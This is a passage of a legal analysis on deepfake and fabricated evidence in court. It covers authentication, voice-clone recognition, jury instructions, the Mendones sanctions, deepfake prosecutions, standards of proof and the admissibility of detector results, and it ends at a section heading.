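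Walter Huang died in 2018 when his Tesla crashed while on Autopilot. In *Huang v. Tesla*, his family asked the company to admit that Elon Musk had praised the safety of its self-driving features at a 2016 conference, which was on video. Tesla would neither confirm nor deny the statements, and pointed out that Musk, like many public figures, is often the subject of deepfakes. In April 2023 Judge Evette Pennypacker called this position "deeply troubling" because it would let famous people disown anything they said in public. She tentatively ruled that Musk should answer questions about the statements under oath. This remedy takes little effort when the supposed speaker is available, since he has to say whether he spoke the words.

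In *Valenti v. Dfinity*, a federal securities case in California, Dfinity used secretly recorded videos of the lawyer Kyle Roche to seek the disqualification of his former firm, which represented the plaintiff. Raising the possibility of deepfakes did not defeat the request, because there was no evidence that anyone had fabricated these videos.

At the first trial over the January 6, 2021, attack on the US Capitol, Guy Reffitt's lawyer suggested to the jury that some of the images could be deepfakes. Prosecutors had footage from Reffitt's helmet camera, recordings his son had secretly made of him at home, and testimony from the son and from a man who had travelled to Washington with Reffitt. The jury convicted Reffitt on all five counts in under four hours. Even if jurors had doubted one recording, they had others from different people and devices, and two witnesses who could describe what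 they had seen and heard.

In *United States v. Khalilian*, the defence objected that a voice recording might be a deepfake. Prosecutors offered to call a witness who knew the defendant's voice, and the judge said that this would probably be enough to admit the recording. That answer followed an established rule that predates voice cloning.

Canadian law starts from a similarly low bar. Under section 31.1 of the Canada Evidence Act, the party offering an electronic document needs evidence "capable of supporting a finding" that it is what it appears to be. In *R. v. C.B.* (2019), Ontario's Court of Appeal held that a trial judge was wrong to discount text messages over possible tampering when no evidence gave that possibility an air of reality. The Supreme Court of Canada seemed to set a stricter test for video in *R. v. Nikolovski* (1996), which referred to first establishing that the tape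 had not been altered. In *R. v. Bulldog* (2015), Alberta's Court of Appeal read this as requiring only that the recording be substantially accurate and fair.

### Recognising a voice

Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(5) lets a witness identify a voice if they have ever heard it in circumstances that connect it with the alleged speaker. One earlier conversation may be enough. The rule is based on the assumption that if a recording sounds like Anna, the speaker is probably either Anna or someone who happens to sound like her, and that her friends can usually tell the two apart.

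Software could also have produced the sound by cloning Anna's voice from samples. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid (2025) played listeners pairs of clips. When a pair contained a clone and a genuine recording of the same person, listeners judged them to be the same speaker about 80% of the time.

Suppose that Anna's brother would recognise her in 95% of genuine recordings and mistake 5% of similar-sounding strangers for her. If the only alternative to Anna is a stranger, his recognition has a likelihood ratio of 95 ÷ 5 = 19. If the alternative is a clone that he would recognise as Anna 80% of the time, the ratio is 95 ÷ 80, or about 1.2, so his testimony hardly helps to distinguish Anna from the clone. The 80% comes from people who did not know the speakers. A brother might do better, but he might also do worse,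 because a poor telephone line can hide a clone's faults.

Recognizing the voice is still useful because it rules out a stranger speaking in their own voice, which narrows the dispute to whether Anna spoke or someone cloned her voice. Deciding between those two possibilities requires other evidence.

- **The source of the message.** Phone company records may show that it came from Anna's number. That is harder to fake than her voice, though a thief could have had her phone.
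- **What the speaker knew.** The message may mention something that few people knew. This helps only if a forger could not have learned it, and the FaceStealer hackers, for example, had read their victims' old messages.
- **What happened next.** In the earlier example of the unpaid loan, suppose the message promises $500 on Friday and $500 arrives from the borrower's account that day. A forger would have had to predict the payment or cause it.
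- **The other side of the conversation.** Someone who was in the room can say what they heard, as Reffitt's son did.

Watching a fake video can change what a witness remembers, so an investigator should write down the witness's account before playing the recording. In *Can Fabricated Evidence Induce False Eyewitness Testimony?* (2010), Kimberley Wade, Sarah Green and Robert Nash had people play a gambling game beside another participant, and later showed some of them a doctored video in which the other player cheated. Nearly 40% of those who watched it agreed to sign a statement that they had seen the cheating happen, compared with about 10% of those who only heard that such a video existed.

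### What an opponent should bring

To be believed, a party who claims that a recording is fake should give the judge a reason to doubt that particular recording, even if no rule requires it. Draft Rule 901(c) would make this a formal requirement in federal courts.

| What the opponent offers | Why it bears on this recording | What might answer it |
|---|---|---|
| "Anyone can clone a voice now" | It doesn't | Nothing needed |
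| A specific anomaly, such as lips that stay open on every "b" after 0:42 | It can show where someone may have changed the file | An original without the fault, or proof of dubbing |
| A conflicting fact, such as border records that put the speaker abroad | The event may not have happened as the recording suggests | A wrong date on the file |
| A sworn statement: "I never said those words" | Someone with knowledge denies it and will face questions | Witnesses to the conversation |
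| An expert's finding that someone joined two recordings | It explains how someone made the fake | The complete recordings, or another expert |

A fact that conflicts with the recording is usually the most persuasive support for a claim that it is fake. A judge can understand it without an expert, the other side can check it, and it remains useful even as generators improve. An anomaly in the recording is more useful if the party challenging it has looked for the same fault in genuine recordings that went through the same app. Otherwise, the party offering the recording can attribute the anomaly to compression, often correctly.

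An affidavit should deny the event in plain terms. "I do not recall saying this" leaves open the possibility that the witness said it, and "the recording does not sound like me" is only an opinion about the sound. A specific sworn denial is riskier for a liar than having a lawyer suggest that the recording is fake, because someone who swears falsely can be prosecuted for perjury. In a criminal case, the defendant may have good reasons not to testify, and the jury must not hold that silence against him, but someone else may be able to swear that he was elsewhere. In US federal civil cases, Rule 11 also requires lawyers to have a reasonable basis for the factual claims and denials they sign.

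An opponent should ask for the original file, the device and the account records as soon as the recording appears. If the proponent has the original but refuses to hand it over, the judge can take that into account. In New York the claim of fabrication first came up on appeal, too late for anyone to call witnesses about it, and the Family Court then had the videos destroyed.

The opponent does not have to prove that the recording is fake. In the loan dispute, the borrower's telephone records and expert testimony would not keep the message out of evidence, but the jury could weigh them against the lender's testimony.

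### Experiments on the liar's dividend

The best research on whether false denials work has studied voters. *The Liar's Dividend* (2025), by Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno, reports five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned of real scandals involving politicians, then read invented responses in which the politician dismissed the story as misinformation. Some responses stressed that nobody can tell what is true any more, while others blamed political opponents and appealed to supporters for loyalty.

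Among participants who had read about the scandal, both kinds of denial increased support for the politician more than an apology or silence did. The denials had little effect on participants who had watched it on video. The false claims did not reduce general trust in the media.

That is somewhat reassuring for courts, since jurors usually see or hear the recording itself. It also suggests that a written transcript is more vulnerable to a false denial than the video it came from. But video may not keep this advantage, because the experiments took place before convincing video generators were widely available, and Müller and Choong have since found that listeners reject more genuine speech than they did in 2021. Jurors also differ from survey participants in ways that could make a false denial either less or more likely to succeed. They hear cross-examination and deliberate together, but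 in a criminal trial the defence needs only a reasonable doubt, which is far less than a politician needs to win back a voter.

Warnings about deepfakes, like denials, can lead people to doubt genuine videos. John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow (2022), in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, found that warned participants were no better at spotting manipulated political videos and more inclined to call genuine ones fake. Andrew Lewis and colleagues (2023), in *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, told people that at least one of five videos was a deepfake. Only 21.6% picked out just the fake, and everyone else wrongly chose at least one genuine video.

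Little research has examined how mock jurors respond when a lawyer calls a genuine recording a deepfake. The closest evidence on how a judge's warning would affect jurors comes from studies of other kinds of doubtful testimony.

### Whether to give jurors a special instruction

A judge could tell jurors that AI can produce convincing fakes and that they should examine recordings carefully. One argument for this is that jurors may assume a judge who admits an exhibit believes it is genuine. Some of their ideas about AI are also years out of date, so they may rely on signs, such as odd blinking, that good fakes no longer have.

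The argument against warning jurors about deepfakes is that it may make them doubt everything. New Jersey introduced a comparable warning about eyewitnesses, a detailed jury instruction on why identifications go wrong. Athan Papailiou, David Yokum and Christopher Robertson (2015), in *The Novel New Jersey Eyewitness Instruction Induces Skepticism but Not Sensitivity*, showed 335 mock jurors a 35-minute murder trial with either a strong or a weak identification. The odds of a guilty vote were about two and a half times as high with a standard instruction as with New Jersey's. But the New Jersey instruction reduced belief in strong and weak identifications equally, so it did not help jurors tell them apart. The deepfake warnings that Ternovski and colleagues tested also increased doubt without helping people tell real from fake.

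A general warning would be particularly harmful where nobody has offered evidence of fabrication. The judge would be taking the first step of the deepfake defence for the defendant, with more authority than any lawyer has. Keeping a baseless suggestion from the jury is also better than correcting it later. Nancy Steblay and colleagues (2006) combined 48 studies of inadmissible evidence and found that telling jurors to disregard it did not remove its influence on their verdicts, though explaining why the evidence was inadmissible seemed to help.

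The case for an instruction is much stronger when both sides have real evidence. The judge can then limit the instruction to the disputed exhibit, as the trial judge did in *Belt* by telling jurors to decide how the gaps affected the footage. In the loan case, the judge might say: "You have heard evidence that someone generated this message and evidence that the borrower recorded it. I have not decided which is true. Consider where the message came from, who had it, and whether other evidence supports or contradicts it." This corrects jurors' likely misunderstanding of what admitting the message means and directs them to evidence they can assess, without telling them how common deepfakes are or asking them to listen for one.

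## Proving in court that a recording or identity was fabricated

A party can keep a suspect recording from the jury without proving that it is fake. But a party who wants the court to end the other side's lawsuit, award damages or convict someone must prove that the recording or identity is fake, and usually also that the person they accuse knew it.

### The Mendones exhibits

Ariel and Maridol Mendones sued the property company Cushman & Wakefield in Alameda County, California, in a landlord-tenant dispute. They had no lawyer, according to Legal Futures' *The next frontier of AI in the courts*. In March 2025 they asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, and filed videos, photographs and messages in support. Judge Victoria Kolakowski suspected that someone had used AI to make or alter nine of the exhibits.

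Two of the videos, exhibits 6A and 6C, appeared to show a witness called Geri Haas. The plaintiffs had also filed exhibit 36, which looked like a real recording of Haas, so the judge could compare them. In findings quoted by Berman, a lawyer who writes about electronic evidence, the judge said the figures in 6A and 6C slightly resembled Haas but had a different accent, rhythm and manner. They spoke in a monotone without natural pauses, their mouths did not match the words, and the video looped.

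Other exhibits had simpler faults. A photograph from a Ring security camera showed a man in colour against a black-and-white background. The plaintiffs said one exhibit came from Instagram and another from a Zoom group chat, but both had the same menu bar. Kolakowski found that these two were products of AI "or, at least, were materially altered", eDiscovery Today reports. Anyone with an ordinary image editor could have made the photograph, and perhaps the messages too, but the choice of tool made no difference for the purpose of a sanction.

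At a hearing on June 12, Maridol Mendones said that some of the witnesses in the suspect exhibits were dead or unreachable. This made the judge more suspicious, and it ruled out the easiest test, asking those witnesses whether they had made the recordings. On July 11 the judge ordered the plaintiffs to answer questions under oath and explain why she should not end their case.

Maridol Mendones replied that AI had been used in all the videos marked 6A to 6D, and that Haas had supplied the testimonial. Her reply conceded much of the point about the videos but left open who had made them and whether the plaintiffs had known. Judge Kolakowski did not believe her. According to the metadata, an iPhone 6 Plus running iOS 12.5.5 had recorded exhibit 6A with its rear camera, but Apple's AI features, called Apple Intelligence, require iOS 18 and a much newer phone.

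This is the weakest part of the ruling. Haas or anyone else could have used one of the many AI video generators from other companies on a computer, then filmed the screen with an old iPhone or written false metadata into the file. Berman compares the point to *Rossbach v. Montefiore*, a federal case in New York in which a defence expert showed that the plaintiff's iPhone 5 could not have displayed an emoji in a text message she relied on. The phone's limits in that case contradicted the plaintiff's claim about what had appeared on it, but an iPhone 6 Plus's inability to run Apple Intelligence is consistent with someone else having made a video with AI.

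The metadata did conflict with the plaintiffs' explanation in another way, because it described an ordinary camera recording. But Kolakowski also suspected that someone had added to the metadata, which included a copyright claim of a kind not normally found there. If so, it was poor evidence of which phone had made the recording. She allowed for this by writing that she was only assuming the metadata was true.

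The comparison with exhibit 36 and the plaintiffs' own concession support her finding that the Haas videos were fake, even without the iPhone evidence. The finding that the plaintiffs acted intentionally needs more support, and the range of false exhibits provides some. A dishonest witness might have given them one fake video, but it is less likely that innocent people also ended up with an altered security photograph and altered messages, and then misdescribed the messages under oath.

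### Why the judge ended the case

Kolakowski considered lesser penalties but thought a fine inadequate, because deepfakes do more damage than the invented case citations for which courts had already punished people. She thought excluding the exhibits would be "effectively toothless", since other fakes might get past her or the defendants. She also worried that exclusion alone would give litigants an incentive to file fakes. If a litigant files ten and the court catches eight, the litigant still has two more useful exhibits than an honest person would have.

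She also declined to refer the plaintiffs to the district attorney, calling a referral "simultaneously too severe and not sufficiently remedial". A prosecution could have led to prison but would not have stopped the plaintiffs from pursuing their civil case with doubtful evidence. Prosecutors could still act without a referral.

The plaintiffs contested Kolakowski's tentative ruling but did not attend the hearing on September 9, 2025. She dismissed the case with prejudice, so they cannot file it again. Legal Tech News' *Alameda County Judge Says Plaintiff Used AI-Generated Fake Evidence, Tosses Case* (2025) quotes her as writing that the sanction would show the public that the court had "zero tolerance" for deepfake evidence. Mealey's *Judge Terminates Case Of Pro Se Plaintiffs She Says Submitted AI-Altered Evidence* (2025) reported in November that the sanction had been upheld.

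Dismissal also ended any valid complaint the plaintiffs had against their landlord. That is a fair penalty for deliberate forgery but a very harsh one for unknowingly submitting a witness's fake, so the evidence of intent deserved more attention than the age of a phone.

### Arrests and charges before anyone tests the evidence

Kolakowski could question the plaintiffs before deciding. Police and prosecutors often act earlier and on less evidence. An arrest or indictment requires only probable cause, which means a reasonable basis for believing that the suspect committed a crime. This is a lower standard than a preponderance of the evidence. A federal grand jury usually hears only the prosecution's side and does not have to follow the ordinary rules on authentication.

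In *United States v. Hernandez*, a 2026 case in the Western District of Texas, a confidential informant pleaded guilty to obstruction of justice after giving federal prosecutors false audiovisual evidence that led to the indictment of an innocent person. The government dismissed the case against that person without explanation, and the falsity was revealed only at the informant's sentencing, according to Esquire Solutions' *Federal Judges Set Bar for Deepfake Evidence Challenges*. The article summarises a survey by the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts.

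Esquire Solutions calls the material false and fabricated but does not attribute it to AI. The informant could have staged a conversation, edited a real recording, or given a genuine one a false description. The inclusion of *Hernandez* in the survey of deepfake challenges does not establish that AI was used, since another case in the survey, *United States v. Sheffler*, turned out to concern a zoomed-in clip. *Hernandez* is therefore good evidence that false recordings can get an innocent person indicted, but not that a deepfake has done so.

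Only 15 of the 931 judges who answered the survey had encountered a party challenging audiovisual evidence as a deepfake. The figure would not include fakes that nobody questioned or most cases that prosecutors dropped.

Melissa Sims says she spent two days in a Florida jail over text messages she never wrote. After she was arrested for battery, a court had ordered her not to contact her former boyfriend while the case was pending. Police arrested her again over messages that appeared to come from her, which she says he fabricated with AI. Prosecutors later dropped the charge that she had broken the order, but that does not establish that he forged the messages or, if he did, that he used AI. Someone can fake a text conversation without AI by saving a second phone's number under another person's name and taking screenshots.

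Police could have started with simple checks, such as looking at the phone number behind the contact name, examining the conversation on both phones, and asking the phone company or messaging service for its records. A phone company's log may not include messages sent over the internet, so a missing entry would not have cleared Sims by itself. But a sender's number that was not hers would have raised serious doubt before she went to jail.

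### A genuine video that the authorities called fake

Investigators can also mistake a real recording for a fake. In March 2021 the district attorney in Bucks County, Pennsylvania, announced that Raffaella Spone had used deepfakes to harass girls on her daughter's cheerleading squad, and news organisations around the world repeated the accusation. The best-known item was a video of a girl vaping. The girl denied that it was real, and police accepted that someone had altered it.

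Outside experts who saw the clip doubted that it was a deepfake. Vapour and the girl's hand passed in front of her face without causing visible faults, although the face-swapping software of the time handled such obstructions badly. The police had relied on the girl's denial and an officer's own viewing of the clip, and had no laboratory finding of manipulation. Within about two months, prosecutors dropped the deepfake allegation. In 2022 a jury convicted Spone of misdemeanour harassment over anonymous messages, an offence that did not require any picture to be false.

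The officer and Kolakowski both judged a video largely by watching it, and the tests of untrained viewers showed that this is a poor method on its own. Kolakowski also had a recording of the same woman that seemed genuine and a sworn statement that AI had been used, while the officer had a denial from a teenager who could have got into trouble for vaping. Before announcing that the video was fake, investigators should have found the phone that recorded it, or the original footage to which someone had supposedly added the girl's face.

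The harassment conviction does not make the deepfake accusation any less mistaken, since someone can harass a person with real pictures.

### When the fake is part of the crime

New Hampshire's deepfake law does require prosecutors to prove falsity. It took effect on January 1, 2025, and the offence is a class B felony, which carries up to seven years in prison. Under the text in State of New Hampshire's *Fraudulent Use of Deepfakes*, prosecutors must prove that:

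1. the defendant knowingly created, distributed or presented a likeness of an identifiable person;
2. someone had digitally altered the person's face, body or voice, so that the person appeared to be someone else or to say or do something they never had;
3. the defendant's purpose was to embarrass, harass, entrap, defame or extort the person, or otherwise harm their finances or reputation.

The law exempts satire and parody. It also exempts work that depends substantially on a human impersonator who does not rely on AI.

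Jaxen Cole, a 21-year-old motorcycle stunt rider from Gilford, was the first person charged under the law. On Valentine's Day 2025 he allegedly posted police body-camera video of himself with Officer John Skehan at the Laconia police station, with the caption "You think this cop will be my valentine?" According to The Laconia Daily Sun, the officer first asks whether Cole had a reason for "taking off" up a hill. He then seems to tell Cole, "you are obviously the best at what you do", and to say how much he enjoys Cole's videos.

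A grand jury indicted Cole on two counts that September. The prosecution seemed to have strong evidence that the recording had been altered, because the police had the original body-camera footage and could compare the two soundtracks. The posts were on accounts associated with Cole. The prosecutor, Alexander Smeaton, said that Cole had used AI to humiliate and harass an officer "for likes on social media".

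Cole's lawyer, Allison Ambrose, argued before trial that the legislature had not meant the law to cover his conduct and that the federal and state constitutions protected the video as satire or parody. Smeaton told The Laconia Daily Sun that Cole had rejected what prosecutors considered a reasonable plea offer.

In September 2026 the jury found Cole not guilty on both counts (Martin, *Jury finds internet personality not guilty on felony deepfake charges*). Jurors do not give reasons for a general verdict. They may have thought the video was a joke, or doubted that Cole meant to harm the officer by making the officer appear to compliment him. Seeming to fawn over a suspect could well embarrass an officer, but prosecutors had to prove that causing embarrassment was Cole's purpose. Jurors could also have doubted that Cole altered the sound or knew that someone else had, though his lawyer described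 a different defence in public.

The difficulty of proving that content is AI-generated does not explain the acquittal well, although *New Hampshire deepfake acquittal highlights evidentiary gap* (Sandle, 2026) presents the verdict as a sign of that difficulty. The statute's definition of a deepfake requires digital alteration, not AI, and prosecutors had an original for comparison. The use of AI would matter mainly if Cole claimed that a human impersonator had supplied the voice. The public arguments were about purpose and satire, which detectors cannot measure.

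An earlier case in the same county shows that jurors may acquit a defendant who admits the fabrication. Steven Kramer, a political consultant, admitted arranging robocalls to thousands of New Hampshire voters in January 2024 that used an AI-generated voice like President Biden's. A Belknap County jury acquitted him of every charge in June 2025, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025). The charges were voter suppression and impersonating a candidate (Ramer, 2025, *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*). Kramer argued that those laws did not apply to what he had done. The Federal Communications Commission had separately fined him $6 million.

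The federal Take It Down Act, by contrast, defines a "digital forgery" as an intimate image made or altered by technological means that a reasonable person could not distinguish from an authentic one. A crude fake that fools nobody would therefore fall outside the definition, even if its maker meant to humiliate someone. James Strahler, an Ohio man, may be the first person convicted under the law, according to ABA Journal's *Man who generated sexually explicit deepfakes may be first convicted*. He pleaded guilty, so the case did not test how prosecutors would prove to a jury that an image meets the definition.

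New Hampshire created a separate felony for a deepfake that gets the person it depicts arrested. The offender must also pay that person's legal expenses, or repay the state if it funded the defence. The law would help someone in Sims's position only if the fake altered a face, body or voice, so it would not cover invented text messages.

### What each standard of proof demands

Standards of proof differ because the costs of error differ. Let p be the probability that the accused person fabricated the evidence. If A is the cost of wrongly finding that they did, and B is the cost of wrongly letting a real fabrication pass, the finding does less expected harm than good when

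(1 − p) × A < p × B

which is the same as p > A ÷ (A + B). If both errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, the preponderance standard. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the threshold is 10 ÷ 11, or about 91%. Courts do not attach numbers like this to reasonable doubt, but the calculation shows why the same evidence can justify ending a lawsuit and still not support a conviction.

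The "clear and convincing" standard falls between these two, and the table sets it at 75% for illustration. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether a judge must meet this standard to dismiss a case as a punishment. The District of Columbia Circuit required it in *Shepherd v. American Broadcasting Companies* (1995), while the Seventh Circuit accepted a preponderance in *Ramirez v. T&H Lemont* (2016). The last two columns give the likelihood ratio required from all the evidence together.

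| Standard | Typical use | Illustrative threshold | Ratio needed from even odds | Ratio needed from a 2% starting chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preponderance | Civil claims; dismissal in some courts | Above 50% | Above 1 | Above 49 |
| Clear and convincing | Dismissal in other courts | 75% | 3 | 147 |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | Criminal conviction | 91% | 10 | 490 |

If a picture has a 2% starting chance of being AI-generated, flags from two or more of Ali's five image tools, which together have a likelihood ratio of about 46, would not quite raise that chance to a preponderance. The flags are also evidence only of whether the picture is AI-generated, while a forgery charge requires proof of who made or used the fake and what they knew. Jurors who are 99% sure that someone altered the officer's voice, but only 60% sure that Cole meant to embarrass him, should acquit.

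Evidence from the alleged fabricator is often the most useful because it can answer several of these questions at once. The informant in Texas admitted guilt, and Kramer admitted arranging the calls. In the Pikesville case, the best proof came from the athletic director's own phone. A known original is the best proof that a recording was altered, but it may not show who altered it. An odd-looking face is weaker evidence of both the alteration and who did it.

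The harm from missing a fake also depends on what the court does next. If Kolakowski had wrongly accepted the Haas videos, she might have given the plaintiffs judgment without a trial. But if a judge wrongly admits one disputed photograph in a case with ten honest witnesses, the jury can still reject it. Courts should therefore require more proof of forgery before dismissing a claim than before ordering a party to produce the original file.

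### Proving that nobody by that name exists

It is also hard to prove that an identity was fabricated, because no test can show directly that a person does not exist. The accuser has to disprove specific claims that would have left records if they were true. Suppose an employer sues a recruitment agency for knowingly supplying an invented engineer. The employer could show that the university has no record of her degree, that the passport office never issued her passport number, and that her salary went to an account in the agency owner's name.

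The Federal Rules of Evidence allow evidence that a record is missing. Under Rule 803(10), an official can certify that a diligent search of public records found nothing, and Rule 803(7) covers gaps in records that a business keeps regularly. Such evidence is only as reliable as the search. A university clerk who looks under a married name may miss a degree awarded under a maiden name, so an employer checking the degree should ask for searches by date of birth and earlier names.

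The payment of the engineer's salary into the agency owner's bank account is stronger evidence that she was invented than her missing degree. A real engineer could have lied about her education, but an honest agency would have to explain why its owner received her salary. Showing that her profile picture was AI-generated would add little, since real applicants use generated portraits too.

### Sanctions, perjury and obstruction

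Courts punished forged evidence long before generative AI. In *Aoude v. Mobil Oil* (1989), a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of a lawsuit because the plaintiff had attached a fabricated purchase agreement to his complaint. In *Rossbach* (2023), the Second Circuit also upheld the dismissal of a lawsuit over fabricated evidence, but it set aside a monetary sanction against the plaintiff's lawyer because the trial judge had not found that the lawyer acted in bad faith rather than just carelessly.

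Perjury requires a false statement under oath that matters to the case and that the speaker does not believe. A video is not a sworn statement, so a charge would usually concern the declaration that vouches for it. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), the Supreme Court held that an answer that is literally true but misleading is not perjury, so the questions have to be precise. A litigant can more easily give such an answer to "Is this video accurate?" than to "Who operated the software that produced exhibit 6A?"

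A person can commit obstruction without lying under oath. Under section 1519 of Title 18, anyone who falsifies a record or object to impede a federal investigation faces up to 20 years in prison. California makes it a felony to prepare a false record or "other matter or thing" for deceitful use in a trial. Neither law requires the use of AI, so prosecutors can also use them against someone who stages a conversation with two actors.

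Knowledge is usually the hardest part to prove. The explanation that Haas supplied the videos did not persuade Kolakowski, but a criminal jury that thought it might be true would have to acquit. The threat of prosecution can also make the facts harder to establish in the civil case. A litigant who fears a criminal charge may refuse to answer questions, and if they validly claim the privilege against self-incrimination, in California the court may not hold that against them.

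Some states let victims sue for compensation. Morrison Foerster notes that New Hampshire allows both a civil action and a prosecution over the knowing use of a deepfake likeness. A civil claim is easier to prove than a criminal charge because it normally requires only a preponderance of the evidence, but winning is of little use if the person who made the deepfake has no money or the victim cannot find them.

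### Parties who cannot pay an expert

Challenging authenticity can be slow and expensive, so false evidence may get through, according to the International Bar Association's *Authenticating evidence in the age of AI*. Courts have the same problem. Kolakowski still suspected other exhibits but wrote that she lacked the "time, funding, or technical expertise" to determine whether they were authentic. She did not have to resolve this because the fakes she had already found were enough to end the case. A judge whose only suspect exhibit was one doubtful recording would have had to decide whether it was authentic.

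The prosecution can use police laboratories, and poor defendants have some access to public funds. A federal court can pay for an expert under the Criminal Justice Act if the defence needs one and the defendant cannot afford one. Civil litigants generally have no right to a publicly funded expert. Federal Rule of Evidence 706 allows a judge to appoint a neutral expert in a civil case, but the parties normally pay, in shares that the judge sets.

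A party with little money should begin with questions that do not need an expert. A tenant who says that her landlord forged a voice message can ask for the original file, the phone, and a sworn account of who recorded the message, when and where. She can also ask to question the supposed witness, and can check any claim by the landlord that the witness has died or cannot be found. Kolakowski found most of the faults in *Mendones* by comparing exhibits, reading menu bars and asking how the plaintiffs had obtained the material.

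These steps may not be enough against a careful forger. In federal civil cases, the tenant can also ask the landlord to admit formally that software generated the message. If he refuses and she later proves it, Rule 37 generally lets her recover the reasonable cost of doing so, including lawyers' fees. She still has to pay an examiner first, and she will not get that money back if the result is inconclusive.

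## Presenting detector results and expert opinion

A party who can afford an examiner still has to get the examiner's finding into evidence. Suppose the Chicago landlord who says his tenant's video is a deepfake has an examiner run it through a commercial detector, which returns a score of 86%. The landlord can use that result to ask the judge to exclude the video or to persuade the jury not to believe it. Under Rule 104(a), only the evidence rules on privilege bind a federal judge who is deciding a preliminary question, so the judge may read a detector report that the jury will never see. To put the score before a jury, the landlord normally has to call the examiner as an expert witness.

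A party who wants to use an examiner's opinion at trial must disclose it beforehand, with the reasons and data behind it. The other side can then challenge the examiner's methods, hire its own expert, and ask the judge to exclude the testimony.

### Rule 702 and the *Daubert* factors

Rule 702 governs expert testimony in federal courts, and many states have a similar rule. The party calling the expert must show that, more likely than not, the expert's knowledge will help the jury, the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data, the methods are reliable, and the expert has applied them reliably to the case. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court told judges to consider whether anyone has tested the method, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it produces errors, whether standards control its use, and whether specialists generally accept it. The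 list is flexible, and a method can pass without meeting every item.

Someone has almost certainly tested the landlord's detector, because developers constantly test their products. It matters more who ran the tests and on which files. A vendor's results on its own collection are weaker support than an outsider's results on files the vendor never saw. A vendor may also update a commercial product every few weeks, and a peer-reviewed article about an old version does not establish how the current one performs. The judge needs to know how often the detector misses fakes and how often it wrongly flags genuine files, not just a single accuracy figure.

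AI-detection tools lack universally accepted standards, according to *86% fake* (Zotovic, Pusey and Ramkissoon, 2026), whereas the analysis of metadata and file structure is well established. A laboratory can partly make up for this with a written procedure that fixes the detection threshold in advance and sets out what the examiner should do when two tools disagree. Without one, an examiner could try six detectors and report only the one that flagged the video.

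The judge can admit part of the report and exclude the rest. The examiner may also have found that a conversion program saved the file and that the shadows on the wall are inconsistent. Another examiner can check both findings by hand, so a judge could admit them and exclude the 86% figure.

### What validation has to match

Detectors that did well on laboratory files often failed on reposted video, so the landlord has to show that this detector works on files like the tenant's. Her file is a short, recompressed clip at 1280 × 720 pixels. A suitable test set would contain genuine clips from several phones of the same period, and fakes made with the face-swapping, lip-synchronising and video-generating software available by March 2026. The examiner would compress every clip in the same way as the disputed file and test it with the same version of the detector. A collection from 2024 would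 be inadequate because it contains nothing from newer generators. The expert should say that even a current collection cannot cover a private tool that nobody else has seen.

The set also has to be large enough to support the claimed false-alarm rate. By the method Ali used for a run without false alarms, an examiner needs about 370 genuine clips, none of them falsely flagged, to conclude that the rate is below 1%. The clips should show many people and places, because 370 clips of one kitchen would be little more than the same test repeated.

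Few landlord-tenant disputes justify that much work. If nobody has done it, the examiner should say that the error rate for this kind of file is unknown, and the judge has a good reason to exclude the score. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Supreme Court held that a judge may exclude an opinion if there is "too great an analytical gap" between it and the data. A detector's near-perfect results on clean laboratory files leave such a gap when the disputed video has passed through several apps.

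### General acceptance under *Frye*

A Chicago landlord's case would probably be heard in an Illinois court, which would apply a different test. Illinois, New York, Washington and several other states follow *Frye v. United States* (1923), in which a federal appeals court excluded the results of an early lie detector test because specialists had not generally accepted the method. Under *Frye*, the judge considers whether the relevant scientific community generally accepts a new method.

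Whether a court accepts a detector's result can depend on how the judge defines the method. Researchers widely accept the general technique of training software on known real and fake files. But if the method is defined as using one particular product on recompressed phone video, it may be that hardly anyone outside the company has studied it. The narrower definition is fairer because individual detectors have failed even though the general technique is accepted.

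The tenant could also quote the companies that make AI generators. According to the minutes attached to Furman's report, Capra told the rules committee in May 2026 that even these companies cannot find a reliable way to detect generated fabrications. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave courts a similar warning about deepfake evidence that October. These broad statements make general acceptance hard to claim, though they do not prove that every detector fails on every kind of file.

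New methods have the most difficulty meeting the *Frye* standard. An excellent detector released six weeks ago would probably fail. Results from a long-accepted technique may be admitted even if the examiner used it on an unsuitable file, unless the tenant can exclude them under another rule.

### *State v. Puloka* and enhanced video

A Washington court applied *Frye* to an AI tool in *State v. Puloka*. Prosecutors had charged Joshua Puloka with three counts of murder over a 2021 shooting, and he claimed self-defence. A bystander's ten-second phone video of it was already in evidence. Greenberg Traurig's *Washington Court Rejects Novel Use of AI-Enhanced Video in Trial* explains that the defence also wanted to show an AI-enhanced version, because the original was blurred and low-resolution. The defence expert had made this version with a program from Topaz Labs and, according to Criminal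 Legal News' *When AI Invents the Pixels*, had no forensic training.

Judge Leroy McCullogh excluded the enhanced video on March 29, 2024. According to Duane Morris' *Artificial . . . evidence?*, film-makers use the program widely, but the judge held that the relevant community was forensic video analysts, who had not accepted it. The State's expert persuaded the judge that the program had added about sixteen times as many pixels as the source contained and "created false image detail", according to the order quoted in Criminal Legal News' *Digital Parallel Construction*.

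Expert Witness Profiler's *Washington Court Rules against Admitting AI-Enhanced Video as Evidence* (2024) reports that the exhibit also failed under the state's versions of Rules 702 and 403. SiliconANGLE's *US judge rules video evidence enhanced by AI is not admissible* (2024) quotes McCullogh's view that it would muddle eyewitness testimony and could lead to a "trial within a trial" about the software. The jury could still watch the original, so the defence lost only what the software had added. One trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts, but the reasoning is sound.

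*Puloka* is only a partial guide to detectors. An enhancement tool makes a new picture, and jurors may take an invented detail for something the camera recorded. A detector leaves the recording unchanged and produces an assessment of it, so it needs different validation. An examiner can test an enhancement tool by blurring and shrinking sharp footage, enhancing it, and comparing the result with the original. Testing a detector requires files known to be real or fake.

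Enhancement tools can also interfere with detectors. An enhanced copy of a genuine video contains generated detail, so a detector may correctly flag the copy even though the event took place. The examiner should therefore test the original.

### Experts who could not explain their AI tools

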